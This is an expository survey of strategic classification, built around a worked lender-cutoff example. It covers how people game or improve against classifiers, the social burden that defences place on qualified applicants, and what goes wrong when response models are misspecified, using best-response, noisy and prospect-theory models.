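# Classifiers and the people who respond to them: how wrong assumptions about behaviour cause social harm

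## How people respond to a classifier, and what a designer must assume

Many lenders decide on a loan by comparing the applicant's credit score with a cut-off. American scores run from 300 to 850, and around 2003 lenders commonly required at least 620 for their better ("prime") interest rates, according to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021). A rule like this is a classifier, a procedure that turns facts about a person into a decision such as accept or reject. A classifier can be a single cut-off or a statistical model that weighs dozens of facts. Banks, employers, colleges and welfare agencies use them. Each recorded fact used in the decision is called a feature.

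A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. A person is qualified if they have the true property that the classifier tries to detect, which papers call the label. Nobody can look up this property on the day of the application. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes features as a layer between the true properties and the decision. The true properties shape the features, and the decision depends on the features alone. For example, a school wants to know how much a student has learned, but it sees a test score instead.

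Loan applicants who know that their credit score counts can pay off old debts, which raises the score and leaves the household better able to carry a new loan. Changing features by becoming more qualified in this way is called improvement. Applicants can also open extra credit lines at well-chosen times, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes as routine even among Americans who are already creditworthy. This is gaming, because it changes an applicant's features without making them more qualified.

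People can game a classifier without being dishonest. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school, so an admissions office might want to consider the number of books at home. Without breaking any rule, parents who heard of this could fill the attic with books nobody will read, and their child would learn nothing from them.

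The same act could often be either improvement or gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and add to. An applicant who writes more of this code to get the job has improved if writing it makes people better engineers, but has gamed the screening if good engineers merely happen to write more of it. To tell which, one has to answer the counterfactual question of how skilled the applicant would be with the new features, given what the features were before. Miller and colleagues score a rule by the average qualification after people respond minus the average before. If the difference is above zero, the rule gives people an incentive to improve, and otherwise an incentive to game.

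An institution can rarely tell from its records whether someone has improved or gamed the classifier. In the model in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), the institution sees only the sum of a feature's starting value, the person's improvement effort and their gaming effort. The model also makes the common assumption that gaming is easier than improving.

### Strategic classification as a game

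Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better decision. The usual formulation, from Hardt and colleagues, is a game between a "Jury" (the institution) and a "Contestant" (the applicants). Earlier work on tasks such as spam filtering had treated the contest as zero-sum, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues object that this fits admissions badly, since a good college and a good student both gain when the student gets in.

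Their game has two moves. First the institution publishes a rule f. Then each person, starting with features x, picks new features x′. Getting from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), which can stand for money, time or trouble, and staying put costs nothing. Let f(x′) be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and let acceptance be worth γ. The person picks the x′ that maximises

γ · f(x′) − c(x, x′).

This choice is called the best response. Jagadeesan and colleagues write the benefit as γ, while Hardt and colleagues fix it at 2 and Milli and colleagues at 1. This difference changes nothing, because only the cost relative to the benefit matters.

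Under these assumptions, a person whom the rule already accepts changes nothing, since a change would bring no gain. A person whom the rule rejects finds the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, and makes it if the cost is below γ. Otherwise they stay as they are.

The designer, whoever builds the classifier and chooses its assumptions, predicts these responses beforehand. Δ(x) is the best response of a person with features x, and y is that person's true qualification. The designer looks for the rule f that makes f(Δ(x)) equal y for as many people as possible, whereas ordinary machine learning would try to make f(x) equal y. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other replies.

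Hardt and colleagues found a simple solution for one natural family of costs. Suppose that every set of features has a price, such as the price of a household's 100 books, and that a person who moves to a more expensive set pays the difference. Then a cut-off on that price works as well as any other rule. Applicants will move up to the cut-off if doing so costs less than acceptance is worth to them, so the designer sets it above the point where acceptance ought to begin, by the amount that acceptance is worth.

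### A lender with a cut-off of 60

Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100, so that any ten-point band holds 10 of every 100 applicants. People who start at 60 or above are qualified, meaning they will repay. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, letting it fall takes none, and a loan is worth 20 units of effort. Raising a score does not make anyone more likely to repay, so any increase counts as gaming.

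A cut-off of 60 would sort these people perfectly if nobody responded to it, but they do. Someone at 50 will climb 10 points because acceptance is worth 20 to them, while someone at 35 would have to climb 25 and stays put. Everyone above 40 ends at 60 or higher (a person at exactly 40 is indifferent, and the counts here ignore such ties). The lender therefore accepts 60 people per 100, and 20 of those 60, or one in three, will not repay.

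A designer who foresees this raises the cut-off to 80. The unqualified applicants closest to qualifying, just below 60, would have to raise their scores by slightly more than 20 points. The loan isn't worth that much to them, so they give up. For everyone between 60 and 80, the loan is still worth the effort of reaching 80. The lender therefore accepts exactly the 40 people per 100 who will repay, which solves the problem from the lender's point of view.

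The higher cut-off is worse for borrowers. Half of the qualified applicants must now raise their scores by 0 to 20 points, 10 on average, to get a loan that a cut-off of 60 would have given them without any effort. That averages 5 points per qualified applicant. The total effort in the population is the same under either cut-off, since 20 people per 100 raise their scores by 10 points on average, but the higher cut-off shifts that effort from people who will not repay to people who will.

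### What counts as a good outcome

Whether a cut-off of 80 is better than one of 60 depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of people whose decision matches their true qualification after they have responded. It is 80% at the cut-off of 60 and 100% at the cut-off of 80. Accuracy is still a standard measure. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), for example, defines the institution's utility as the probability that the decision on the adjusted features equals the label. Accuracy gives equal weight to a bad loan and a refusal to a good borrower, and it does not count effort.

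Milli and colleagues introduced social burden, the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. In symbols, it is the expected value of the smallest c(x, x′) with f(x′) = 1, over people with y = 1. In the example, it is 0 at a cut-off of 60 and 5 at a cut-off of 80. Milli and colleagues proved that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of costs.

Social burden counts the effort a qualified person would need to be accepted, whether or not they make that effort. If the lender goes too far and sets the cut-off at 90, qualified people who score between 60 and 70 need more than 20 extra points, so they give up and get no loan. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead measures the effort that qualified people actually make, which averages 5 points per qualified person at a cut-off of 90, the same as at 80. Social burden rises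 from 5 to 11.25 because it includes the effort that those who gave up would have needed. Milli and colleagues prefer social burden for the related reason that it stays meaningful even if people do not respond as the institution expects. They leave out the effort of unqualified people on the ground that acceptance can hurt them, as a loan hurts someone who then defaults.

The qualification rate is the share of a population that is qualified. In the example it is 40% under every cut-off because nobody in it can improve. Where people can improve, a rule that leads them to study or pay off debts raises the rate, but the gain may not show up in either accuracy or social burden.

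All of these figures are averages, and each can differ between groups. An average burden of 5 can mean that every qualified person bears a burden of 5, or that half of them bear 2 and the other half bear 8. Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the burden on qualified members of one group minus the burden on qualified members of another.

### What the lender had to assume

A cut-off of 80 is right only if applicants behave as the example stipulates. The response model is the designer's assumption about how people will change their features once the rule is in use. The usual assumption is that everyone knows the rule exactly and makes the best response to it. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this "standard microfoundations", and a plainer name is the standard response model. Economists use "microfoundations" to mean deriving the behaviour of a whole population from assumptions about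 individuals, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) places strategic classification in that tradition.

Old loan records do not contain a response model. They can show that people with a score of 60 tend to repay, but they hold nothing about how far a person at 55 would go for a loan under a rule that did not yet exist. The designer has to bring that in from outside. Taken apart, the lender's calculation needs seven assumptions about the applicants:

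1. They calculate perfectly. An applicant at 65 weighs 15 points of effort against a benefit of 20 and climbs exactly 15. One at 59 finds that 21 is too much and does nothing.
2. They know the rule. They have the number 80, and not a rumour of 75 or a vague idea that higher is better.
3. They foresee the result. Fifteen units of effort bring 15 points for certain, and the applicant knows this before starting.
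4. They only game. A person who climbs from 50 to 60 is no likelier to repay than before.
5. They face equal costs. A point takes one unit of effort from everyone, whatever their income or free time, and a loan is worth 20 to everyone.
6. They do not affect one another. There is a loan for each person who reaches the cut-off, and one applicant's climb makes nobody else's harder.
7. They respond once. Applicants adjust to the published cut-off, the lender leaves it where it is, and nothing further happens.

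Rosenfeld's tutorial for machine-learning researchers, *Strategic ML* (2024), lists more than a dozen assumptions in the standard set-up and sorts those about people into what they want, what they know and what they do. Two that are not listed above are that the training data come from people who had not yet adjusted to any rule, and that applicants can respond only by changing their features, though in practice some people look at the requirements and never apply.

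Researchers know that these assumptions are simplifications. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, says that assuming people fully know the rule is useful for analysis but far from the truth, and reports that the vast majority of papers nevertheless assume people make best responses. This assumption is mathematically convenient because a designer who knows how each person will respond can calculate what any rule will lead to. Work from 2026 still starts from these assumptions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) says that most existing papers give both sides full information, including about costs. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) counts uniform costs and a fully known classifier among the simple, well-studied settings, and *Linear Strategic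 Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) calls the classical assumption that qualification never changes "often too restrictive".

### When the response model is wrong

A mismatch between the response model and what people do is misspecification. It can go in either direction. Over-defence is guarding against more gaming than takes place, and under-defence is guarding against less. The lender's two cut-offs, each set against two kinds of applicant, give the simplest cases (figures per 100 applicants):

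| Cut-off | What applicants do | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody changes their score | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Everyone makes the best response | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | Everyone makes the best response | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | Nobody changes their score | 0 | 20 |

The two mismatched cases harm different people, but a designer who looked only at accuracy would call them equally bad, because accuracy is 80% in both. Under-defence leaves the lender with 20 bad loans, while over-defence refuses 20 people who would have repaid, which is half of the qualified applicants.

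The table also shows why ignoring responses is itself an assumption. A designer who fits a rule to past records and sets the cut-off at 60 has assumed, perhaps without realising it, that nobody will change their features in response, or, in terms of the formula, that every useful change costs more than γ. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) notes that much research on learning makes the same assumption, treating a person's data as a fixed input that does not depend on the algorithm. As Rosenfeld points out, training then minimises errors on the original features x, but the finished classifier has to classify Δ(x).

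A designer who keeps the rule secret must still consider how applicants will respond to it, because they may find it out. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

Real applicants will often fall somewhere between the rows of the table, and their behaviour may change over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Few people know how to exploit a rule when it first appears, but many learn later, so a designer who assumes either row throughout will be wrong part of the time. Milli and colleagues suggest keeping the standard response model but raising the cut-off gradually.

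Hardt and colleagues tested how wrong a response model can be before the defence stops helping. They used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places, half of them labelled as spam, and invented a cost for changing each of 15 features. Removing a web link, for instance, had a high cost because the link is often the point of a spam message, while adding words had a low one. They then built a classifier using one cost function and simulated spammers who responded according to another. Their classifier still beat a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier that takes no account of gaming, even when the assumed costs were well off and the spammers did only a little gaming.

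That is decent evidence that a designer can get the costs somewhat wrong and still improve accuracy. It is weaker evidence about people, because the simulated spammers knew the rule and computed their best response to it. The experiment therefore tested errors about costs and the amount of gaming, but not the rest of the standard response model. It also measured only accuracy, so it would have missed any extra trouble for honest reviewers.

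## Assuming that everyone calculates perfectly

Under the standard response model, applicants raise their scores exactly to the cut-off or not at all. In the lender's example, a cut-off of t accepts everyone who started at t − 20 or higher, so the lender had to move it from 60 to 80. In general, the designer sets the cut-off at the highest score that a person who is only just qualified would be willing to reach. That score goes up if raising scores becomes easier or a favourable decision becomes more valuable. The rule then works only if qualified people raise their scores as reliably as the designer assumed.

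### Why accuracy costs qualified people effort

Milli and colleagues prove the trade-off between accuracy and social burden using the outcome likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given set of features is qualified. Their theorem covers costs that they call outcome monotonic. Under such costs, moving to features with a lower likelihood is free (for example, it is easy to go bankrupt), while moving to features with a higher likelihood costs more the higher the target likelihood and the lower the starting one.

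The theorem starts from the rule that would be most accurate if nobody responded, which accepts everyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. Any rule that is more accurate than this one after people respond also imposes a higher social burden. The proof runs as follows:

1. A rejected person looks for the cheapest features that the rule accepts. Under these costs, the cheapest are those with the lowest accepted likelihood. Nothing else about the rule matters, so every rule, however complicated, works like a single cut-off on likelihood.
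2. Lowering the cut-off below 50% only lets in more people who are probably unqualified, which cannot raise accuracy. A more accurate rule must therefore have a higher cut-off.
3. A higher cut-off makes acceptance at least as expensive for everyone, and strictly more expensive for the people it newly shuts out. Some of those people are qualified, because the theorem assumes that every set of features leaves some chance of it. The average cost to qualified people therefore rises.

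A lender whose cut-off is too high, at 90, can lower it to 80 and improve accuracy while also reducing the burden. Between 60 and 80, the lender has to trade accuracy against burden, but can compromise. A cut-off of 70 produces 10 bad loans per 100 applicants, half as many as a cut-off of 60, and the burden is 1.25, a quarter of the burden at 80. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 adds little burden because only a quarter of the qualified applicants start below 70, and they are all close to it.

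Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually pick a point inside this range, whereas most earlier work considered only its two ends. In one of their examples, the people an aid organisation wants to reach after a natural disaster may find it very hard to change their features. A high cut-off would therefore be cruel, but ignoring gaming would waste scarce supplies. Milli and colleagues also show that raising the cut-off can widen the gap in burden between groups.

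### Looking for the jump at the cut-off

If people raise their scores exactly to the cut-off or not at all, the distribution of scores should show it. With a cut-off of 80, 20 of every 100 applicants would score exactly 80 and nobody would score between 60 and 80. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the standard response model always produces this kind of jump in the distribution unless nobody responds. The jump remains even if raising a score is harder for some people than for others, because the difficulty affects whether they raise their scores but not where they stop. If people can do slightly more than they need to, the scores bunched at the cut-off spread upwards, but the gap below it remains because nobody in the model makes an effort that falls short.

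Jagadeesan and colleagues then looked at three real distributions. A 2003 dataset of FICO scores, the credit scores most American lenders use, has no visible jump at the common cut-off of 620, and people have scores across the whole range. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives a restaurant just below a rounding point a reason to plant fake reviews, but a 2012 study by Anderson and Magruder found no significant jump at those points either.

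New York's high-school exit exams had jumps at the score cut-offs until about 2012 because teachers lifted scores to just above a cut-off while grading. The jumps disappeared after reforms largely took away the teachers' chance to do this.

The exam case is the most informative of the three because students and teachers both had strong reasons to reach the cut-offs, but only teachers could choose a score of exactly 65. The standard response model seems to need people who both know the rule and can control the result exactly. In a Kenyan field experiment, participants who saw the exact rule still landed on both sides of the cut-off, so knowing the rule is not enough.

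The FICO evidence is weaker. As Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use other information and different cut-offs, which could smooth out a jump in the distribution of scores even if every applicant calculated perfectly. A smooth distribution also does not show how much people respond, because it would be smooth if nobody responded and also if many people responded imprecisely. A lender would want different cut-offs in those two cases.

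### When only some people respond

Suppose that a share p of applicants makes the best response and the rest keep their scores, whether or not they are qualified. For a cut-off t between 60 and 80, the lender now makes two kinds of mistake. It refuses the qualified people who start between 60 and t and do not respond, and it accepts the unqualified people who start between t − 20 and 60 and do. The number of mistakes per 100 applicants is

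(1 − p)(t − 60) + p(80 − t).

Raising the cut-off by one point adds 1 − p refusals of good borrowers and removes p bad loans. The best cut-off is therefore 60 when fewer than half of the applicants respond and 80 when more than half do. If exactly half respond, every cut-off from 60 to 80 gives 10 mistakes.

| Share who respond (p) | Unqualified people accepted at 60 | Qualified people refused at 80 |
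|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 |

With p = 0.3, a lender who trusts the standard response model and sets the cut-off at 80 refuses 14 of the 40 qualified applicants. A cut-off of 60 would have accepted only 6 unqualified applicants. With p = 0.7, a cut-off of 80 is the more accurate choice, but it still refuses 6 qualified people because they did not game their scores.

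These figures again give both mistakes equal weight. If one bad loan hurts the lender as much as four mistaken refusals, 80 becomes the better choice once more than 20% of applicants respond. A lender can therefore have sound business reasons for a high cut-off even when most applicants do not respond, although it leads to more refusals of qualified borrowers. The sudden switch from 60 to 80 comes from the evenly spread scores in the example. In a simulation by Jagadeesan and colleagues with bell-shaped scores, the best cut-off also fell as the share of people who did not respond grew.

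### Retraining that never settles

A lender who does not know p might refit the rule to each new batch of applicants and hope that it eventually stops changing. Jagadeesan and colleagues call a rule stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces. They proved that, for rules with a single cut-off, stable rules exist if everyone makes the best response and also if nobody does. If some people respond and others don't, no stable rule exists, however small either group is.

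Take p = 0.9 and a starting cut-off of 80, and suppose the lender eventually learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Only 2 applicants per 100 remain between 60 and 80, all of them qualified people who did not respond. Lowering the cut-off to 60 seems to let the lender accept them without accepting anyone unqualified, because everyone willing to move up has already reached 80. But once the cut-off is 60, 18 unqualified people move up to exactly 60. The lender raises the cut-off to just above them, applicants follow, and this repeats until the cut-off is about 69.5. By then, so many of the people grouped at the cut-off are qualified that excluding the whole group would cost more than returning to 60, so the lender returns to 60 and the cycle begins again.

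In the general proof, the cut-off also swings between the one that would be best if nobody responded and a higher one. In the simulations, the swings were already large when almost everyone responded. But they depend on people bunching at the cut-off, which is mostly absent from the real distributions, so this result is better evidence that the model is fragile than that real lenders will keep switching between cut-offs.

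### The most demanding response model

For their third result, Jagadeesan and colleagues consider all response models in which nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth, and lowering the cut-off never turns anyone's acceptance into a refusal. These include models of people who never respond and of many kinds of people who respond imperfectly. For a single score, and under mild further assumptions, the best cut-off under the standard response model is at least as high as under any other model in this class, so it also imposes the largest social burden.

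The reason is that nobody in the class would go beyond 20 units to get the loan, and the standard response model assumes that everyone would go that far, which is the lender's worst case. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that a designer choosing among plausible response models should not choose the one that harms people most. A lender could argue that guarding against the worst case is prudent, and it may be, but the lender would still have to defend the decision to burden qualified people for its own protection.

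### Applicants who misjudge the cut-off

As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response, in which people still calculate their best response but may misjudge the cut-off. Each person perceives the true cut-off plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The applicant at 65 again faces a cut-off of 80. If they believe it is 77, they climb 12 points and the lender refuses them. If they believe it is 84, they climb 19 points and get the loan with 4 points to spare. If they believe it is 86, they decide the loan is not worth a climb of 21 points and stay at 65.

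The error can represent trouble interpreting the rule or imperfect control over one's own score, so it applies even when the institution publishes everything. Jagadeesan and colleagues add it to the target instead of the final score because random changes to the final score could lead people to spend more than acceptance is worth.

A simpler version shows why misjudgement lowers the best cut-off. Suppose half of the applicants perceive a cut-off 10 points too low and half perceive one 10 points too high. At a true cut-off of 80, those who aim for 70 pass only if they started at 80 or above, and those who aim for 90 try only if they started at 70 or above. The lender refuses 15 qualified people out of every 100 applicants, whereas any cut-off from 60 to 70 would produce only 5 mistakes. Both kinds of misjudgement reduce the number of unqualified people who reach the cut-off, so the lender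 has less need to set it high.

When people are judged on a single score and the effort of raising it grows in proportion to the increase, the best cut-off under noisy response always imposes a strictly lower burden than the best cut-off under the standard response model. In the simulations, more noise meant a lower cut-off. Noise also spreads out the people who would otherwise bunch exactly at the cut-off, so at least locally stable rules exist even when some people do not respond. As the noise level σ shrinks to zero, people's behaviour approaches that in the standard model. A designer could estimate σ by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is.

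A lower social burden here means a lower bar, but not necessarily less wasted effort. The applicant who raised their score by 12 points and got no loan wasted 12 units of effort, which social burden doesn't include.

### Errors that lean one way

Noisy response assumes that errors are centred on zero. Psychologists have long found errors that lean in particular directions, and prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, is the best-known account of them. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build it into a response model with three parts:

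- **Loss aversion.** People weigh effort and losses more heavily than gains of the same size, by a default factor κ of 2.25. In the lender's example, this alone would mean that a loan worth 20 units justifies a climb of only about 9 points. The right cut-off would then be about 69, and a cut-off of 80 would refuse 11 of the 40 qualified applicants.
- **Probability distortion.** People overrate small chances and underrate large ones. With the paper's formula and default setting, a 5% chance counts as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.
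- **Reference bias.** People have only a rough idea of how close they already are to acceptance, for instance to the nearest fifth, and they judge gains and losses from that point.

Let r be this reference point, between 0 and 1, and let q be the chance of acceptance that the person expects after changing features from x to x′. The person chooses the x′ that maximises

w(q)(1 − r)^α − κ · w(1 − q) · r^β − κ · λ · c(x, x′)^β.

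Here w is the distorted probability, λ sets the weight of effort, and α and β make each further unit of gain or loss matter slightly less than the last. The first term is the attraction of acceptance, which is weaker for people who already expect it. The second is the pain of missing an acceptance they expected, and the third is the effort.

Lv and colleagues derive both over-defence and under-defence from these biases. People who think they are far from acceptance may not try, even when someone who calculated perfectly would, and a rule built to stop them then refuses qualified people. In this case, they prove that the loss of accuracy is at least the share of people who were expected to climb but stayed put, multiplied by the rate at which the rule's decision about them changes because they stayed, minus twice the rule's error rate on the features the designer expected. In the lender's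 example with p = 0.3 and a cut-off of 80, 14% of applicants are qualified people who were expected to climb but did not. The rule's decision changes for all of them, and it would have made no errors if they had climbed, so the minimum loss is 14 percentage points, which matches the table above.

Lv and colleagues attribute under-defence to people who change more than expected. With a single cut-off at 80, though, an applicant who reaches 85 gets the same decision as one who reaches 80. The lender is harmed by people the designer expected to give up, such as an applicant at 55 who dreads refusal so much that they raise their score by the full 25 points. By the designer's reckoning, such people spend more than the loan is worth, so their behaviour falls outside the class of models for which Jagadeesan and colleagues proved their worst-case result. The standard response model is therefore the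 lender's worst case only if nobody overspends.

Lv and colleagues trained one classifier on the assumption that people make best responses and another on the assumption that they behave as prospect theory describes. On data about credit-card defaults, the best-response classifier was 76.1% accurate against perfect calculators and 69.5% accurate against biased people. The prospect-theory classifier was 77.0% and 82.4% accurate, respectively. In a mixed population where one person in five calculated perfectly, the best-response classifier was 72.1% accurate and the prospect-theory classifier was 79.1% accurate. Across all six datasets, the best-response classifier was between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points less accurate against biased people than against perfect calculators.

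A further test removed parts of the model. With all three biases, over-defence caused wrongful rejections at a rate of 5.2%, and under-defence caused wrongful acceptances at 3.2%. With probability distortion alone, both rates were above 9%.

All of these responses were simulated. Most of the datasets hold real records, but Lv and colleagues used prospect theory to generate the changes in features, varying the strength of the biases between subgroups. A classifier designed around prospect theory should therefore do well against simulated people who follow it. The results indicate how much worse a classifier could perform with the wrong response model if people had these biases, but they are not evidence that people have them.

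Two smaller tests used real human choices, which Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh collected in 2025 in experiments about hiring and medical treatment. Assuming that people follow prospect theory instead of best responding raised accuracy from 68.4% to 79.8% on the hiring data and from 71.9% to 78.3% on the medical data. It also reduced the average distance between predicted and actual changes by half in the hiring data and by about a third in the medical data. This is better evidence, although the participants were in a study and not applying for a job they needed.

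### Putting burden into the training objective

A better response model can spare people the burden of a defence against gaming that never happens. Some burden remains even when the response model is right, and a designer who cares about it has to say so in the objective. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, do this by training a classifier to minimise

errors after people respond + λ · (total burden on qualified people).

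In this formula, λ is the weight the designer puts on burden, and setting it to zero gives ordinary strategic classification. Suppose the lender considers 10 units of required effort as bad as one wrong decision, so λ is 0.1. Starting from 60, each point added to the cut-off prevents one bad loan and requires one more unit of effort from every qualified person below the cut-off. There are 10 such people when the cut-off reaches 70, so the lender stops there.

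On a dataset of credit-card users, Levanon and Rosenfeld found that a mild penalty greatly reduced burden with little or no loss of accuracy. They got similar results when they rewarded people's overall benefit, or their ability to reverse a refusal at reasonable cost. These results are consistent with the theorem of Milli and colleagues, which applies only when costs depend solely on outcome likelihood, so that every rule reduces to a single cut-off. With many features and other kinds of cost, two rules can be about equally accurate while one demands much less effort, and the penalty helps training find the less demanding rule. The experiment again used simulated people who made best responses, so it is unclear how much the penalty would reduce the burden on people who respond less predictably.

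Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) say in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* that nobody has found an adequate solution to wrongful rejection. They trained neural networks to withstand best responses. In one of their demonstrations, a network trained with an existing method did poorly on the original data but classified every qualified case correctly once people had gamed it, because qualified people were gaming it too. Geary and colleagues warn that people who would never have manipulated anything may then have to do so or risk rejection.

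The accuracy gains were modest. Across nine datasets, the proposed training method changed accuracy by between −0.6 and just under +5 points compared with ordinary training, when tested on simulated people who behaved exactly as the designers expected. If real people respond less, the benefit is smaller and more people are wrongly rejected.

### The case for the standard model

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses a simple model of strategic behaviour to isolate how rules, behaviour and measures of fairness affect one another, and offers it as a baseline for other work. It limits the model to ongoing choices, such as whether to comply with tax law, and excludes facts people can no longer change, such as a criminal record. Idealisation can be valuable when used this way. The theorem of Milli and colleagues assumes perfect calculation, but the mechanism it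 exposes, raising the bar for everyone in order to stop some, does not depend on every applicant calculating correctly.

The model is also easy to compute. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. If the cost of moving grows with the square of the distance, a short formula gives everyone's best response to such a classifier. Geary and colleagues give this as a main reason why research has stayed with linear classifiers, since computing best responses to more complicated ones is generally intractable. Noisy response and prospect theory also need extra numbers, such as σ and κ, that somebody has to measure. Lv and colleagues call the standard model a useful idealisation and a natural baseline, and their own model reduces to it when they remove the biases.

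Ignoring responses altogether can also be much worse than modelling them crudely. Levanon and Rosenfeld reran the spam test of Hardt and colleagues with simulated spammers. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 81% accurate when nobody responded and about 54% accurate once the spammers did. Half of the cases were spam, so 54% is close to guessing. A classifier trained with the correct costs stayed about 80% accurate.

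The same rerun is less reassuring than the original test about what happens when the assumed costs are wrong. The method of Hardt and colleagues assumes that costs take a particular simple form. It reached about 69% when the true costs were close to that form and fell to 50% as they moved away from it.

In another experiment, on artificial data, Levanon and Rosenfeld tied two features together so that nobody could change one without changing the other. A designer who defended against gaming but assumed people could change each feature independently got 52% accuracy, while one who ignored gaming altogether got 89%. A designer who first learned the link from the data got 98%. A precise defence against the wrong response can be worse than no defence, so a designer who adopts the standard model for its convenience still needs evidence about how people can and do change their features.

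## Assuming that people know the rule and read it correctly

A lender who sets the cut-off at 80 expects applicants to aim for 80. They can't do that if the lender keeps the number secret. They may aim for the wrong thing if the lender explains only part of the rule, for instance by telling a refused applicant which facts counted against them. Even applicants who see the whole rule may misread it, so publishing it in full doesn't guarantee the response the lender expects.

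Noisy response is a simple kind of misreading in which people misjudge a single cut-off. When a rule combines several features, as most do, people can also be wrong about which features count most.

### Misreading the weights

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, consider a linear classifier, which compares a weighted total of features with a cut-off. It accepts a person with features x if

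θ · x ≥ θ₀,

where the weights θ add up to 1. People see the weights but perceive them as w(θ), so they make the best response to a rule that the institution doesn't use, w(θ) · x ≥ θ₀. The main example of w borrows the probability distortion of prospect theory, so it shrinks large weights and inflates small ones. At the setting that Ebrahimi and colleagues use in their illustrations, someone facing weights of 0.8 and 0.2 perceives about 0.62 and 0.38.

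Suppose the lender now scores applicants from 0 to 100 on both repayment history and savings, gives these scores weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and requires a total of 70. Applicants read the weights as 0.6 and 0.4. One point on either score takes one unit of effort, and the loan is still worth 20 units. Repayment history has the larger weight on either reading, so anyone who makes an effort puts all of it there. What they get wrong is how much effort they need:

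| Starting scores (repayment, savings) | Points needed | Points the applicant thinks they need | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90 | 5 | 0 | Does nothing and gets no loan |
| 55, 85 | 11.25 | 5 | Stops short and gets no loan |
| 45, 85 | 21.25 | 15 | Spends 15 units on a loan that was out of reach |
| 80, 40 | 0 | 10 | Spends 10 units on a loan that was already certain |
| 70, 55 | 3.75 | 10 | Gets the loan, but spends more than necessary |
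| 65, 40 | 12.5 | 25 | Gives up on a loan that was within reach |

Ebrahimi and colleagues find these six kinds of mistake in their model. In this example, whether applicants overestimate or underestimate the effort they need depends only on their savings, the feature they overrate. Those with savings above 70 underestimate the effort, and those with savings below 70 overestimate it.

If each further point on a feature takes more effort than the last, people spread their effort over several features, and misreading the rule leads them to put some of it into the wrong ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that people who underestimate their distance from the cut-off put too little effort into the features they underrate, while people who overestimate it put too much into the features they overrate.

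### When misreading hurts the institution

Applicants who misread a lender's rule are worse at gaming it, but whether the lender gains depends on which of them fall short of the cut-off. Suppose misreading keeps out 10 applicants who would have reached the cut-off, and 7 of them would have repaid. If a good loan earns the lender 1 and a bad loan costs it 2, the lender forgoes 7 on the good loans and avoids losing 6 on the bad ones, so it ends up worse off.

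The general result compares the same two quantities for everyone who misses the cut-off only because they misread the rule. An institution that doesn't know about the misreading does worse than it would with accurate readers if the value it loses by rejecting the qualified people in this group exceeds the losses it avoids by rejecting the unqualified ones. Otherwise it does at least as well.

An institution that knows how people misread its rule can choose the best rule given their responses, but it may still do worse than it would if they read the rule accurately. Ebrahimi and colleagues construct a two-feature example in which this happens, and in which qualified applicants as a whole benefit from misreading the rule. The institution adjusts the rule to allow for their mistakes, and some of them then get in without any effort. If the rule is fixed, though, misreading it can't make people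 better off and may make them worse off, because they are responding to the wrong target.

### A test with a bar chart

Ebrahimi and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans online in September 2024 to see whether people misread weights in this way. Participants had to advise a family member on preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed them the true weight of every feature. Half the conditions had two features, a résumé and a cover letter, and the other half added an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or very unequal.

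Each participant had 10 hours to divide among the features. The first four hours on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. Participants only had to raise the weighted total as far as possible, not work out whether the applicant would get in.

| Condition | Best use of the 10 hours | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | No more than 6 hours on either | 21 of 27 |
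| Four features, similar weights | No more than 4 hours on any | 14 of 25 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 8 on the résumé, 2 on the cover letter | 5 of 24 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 8 on the interview, 2 on the résumé and cover letter | 1 of 24 |

The drop from 21 of 27 to 5 of 24 overstates the effect of unequal weights, because several different answers counted as correct when the weights were similar, while only one did in the two-feature case with unequal weights. Still, the task did get harder, since the average distance from the best possible total grew with unequal weights and with more features.

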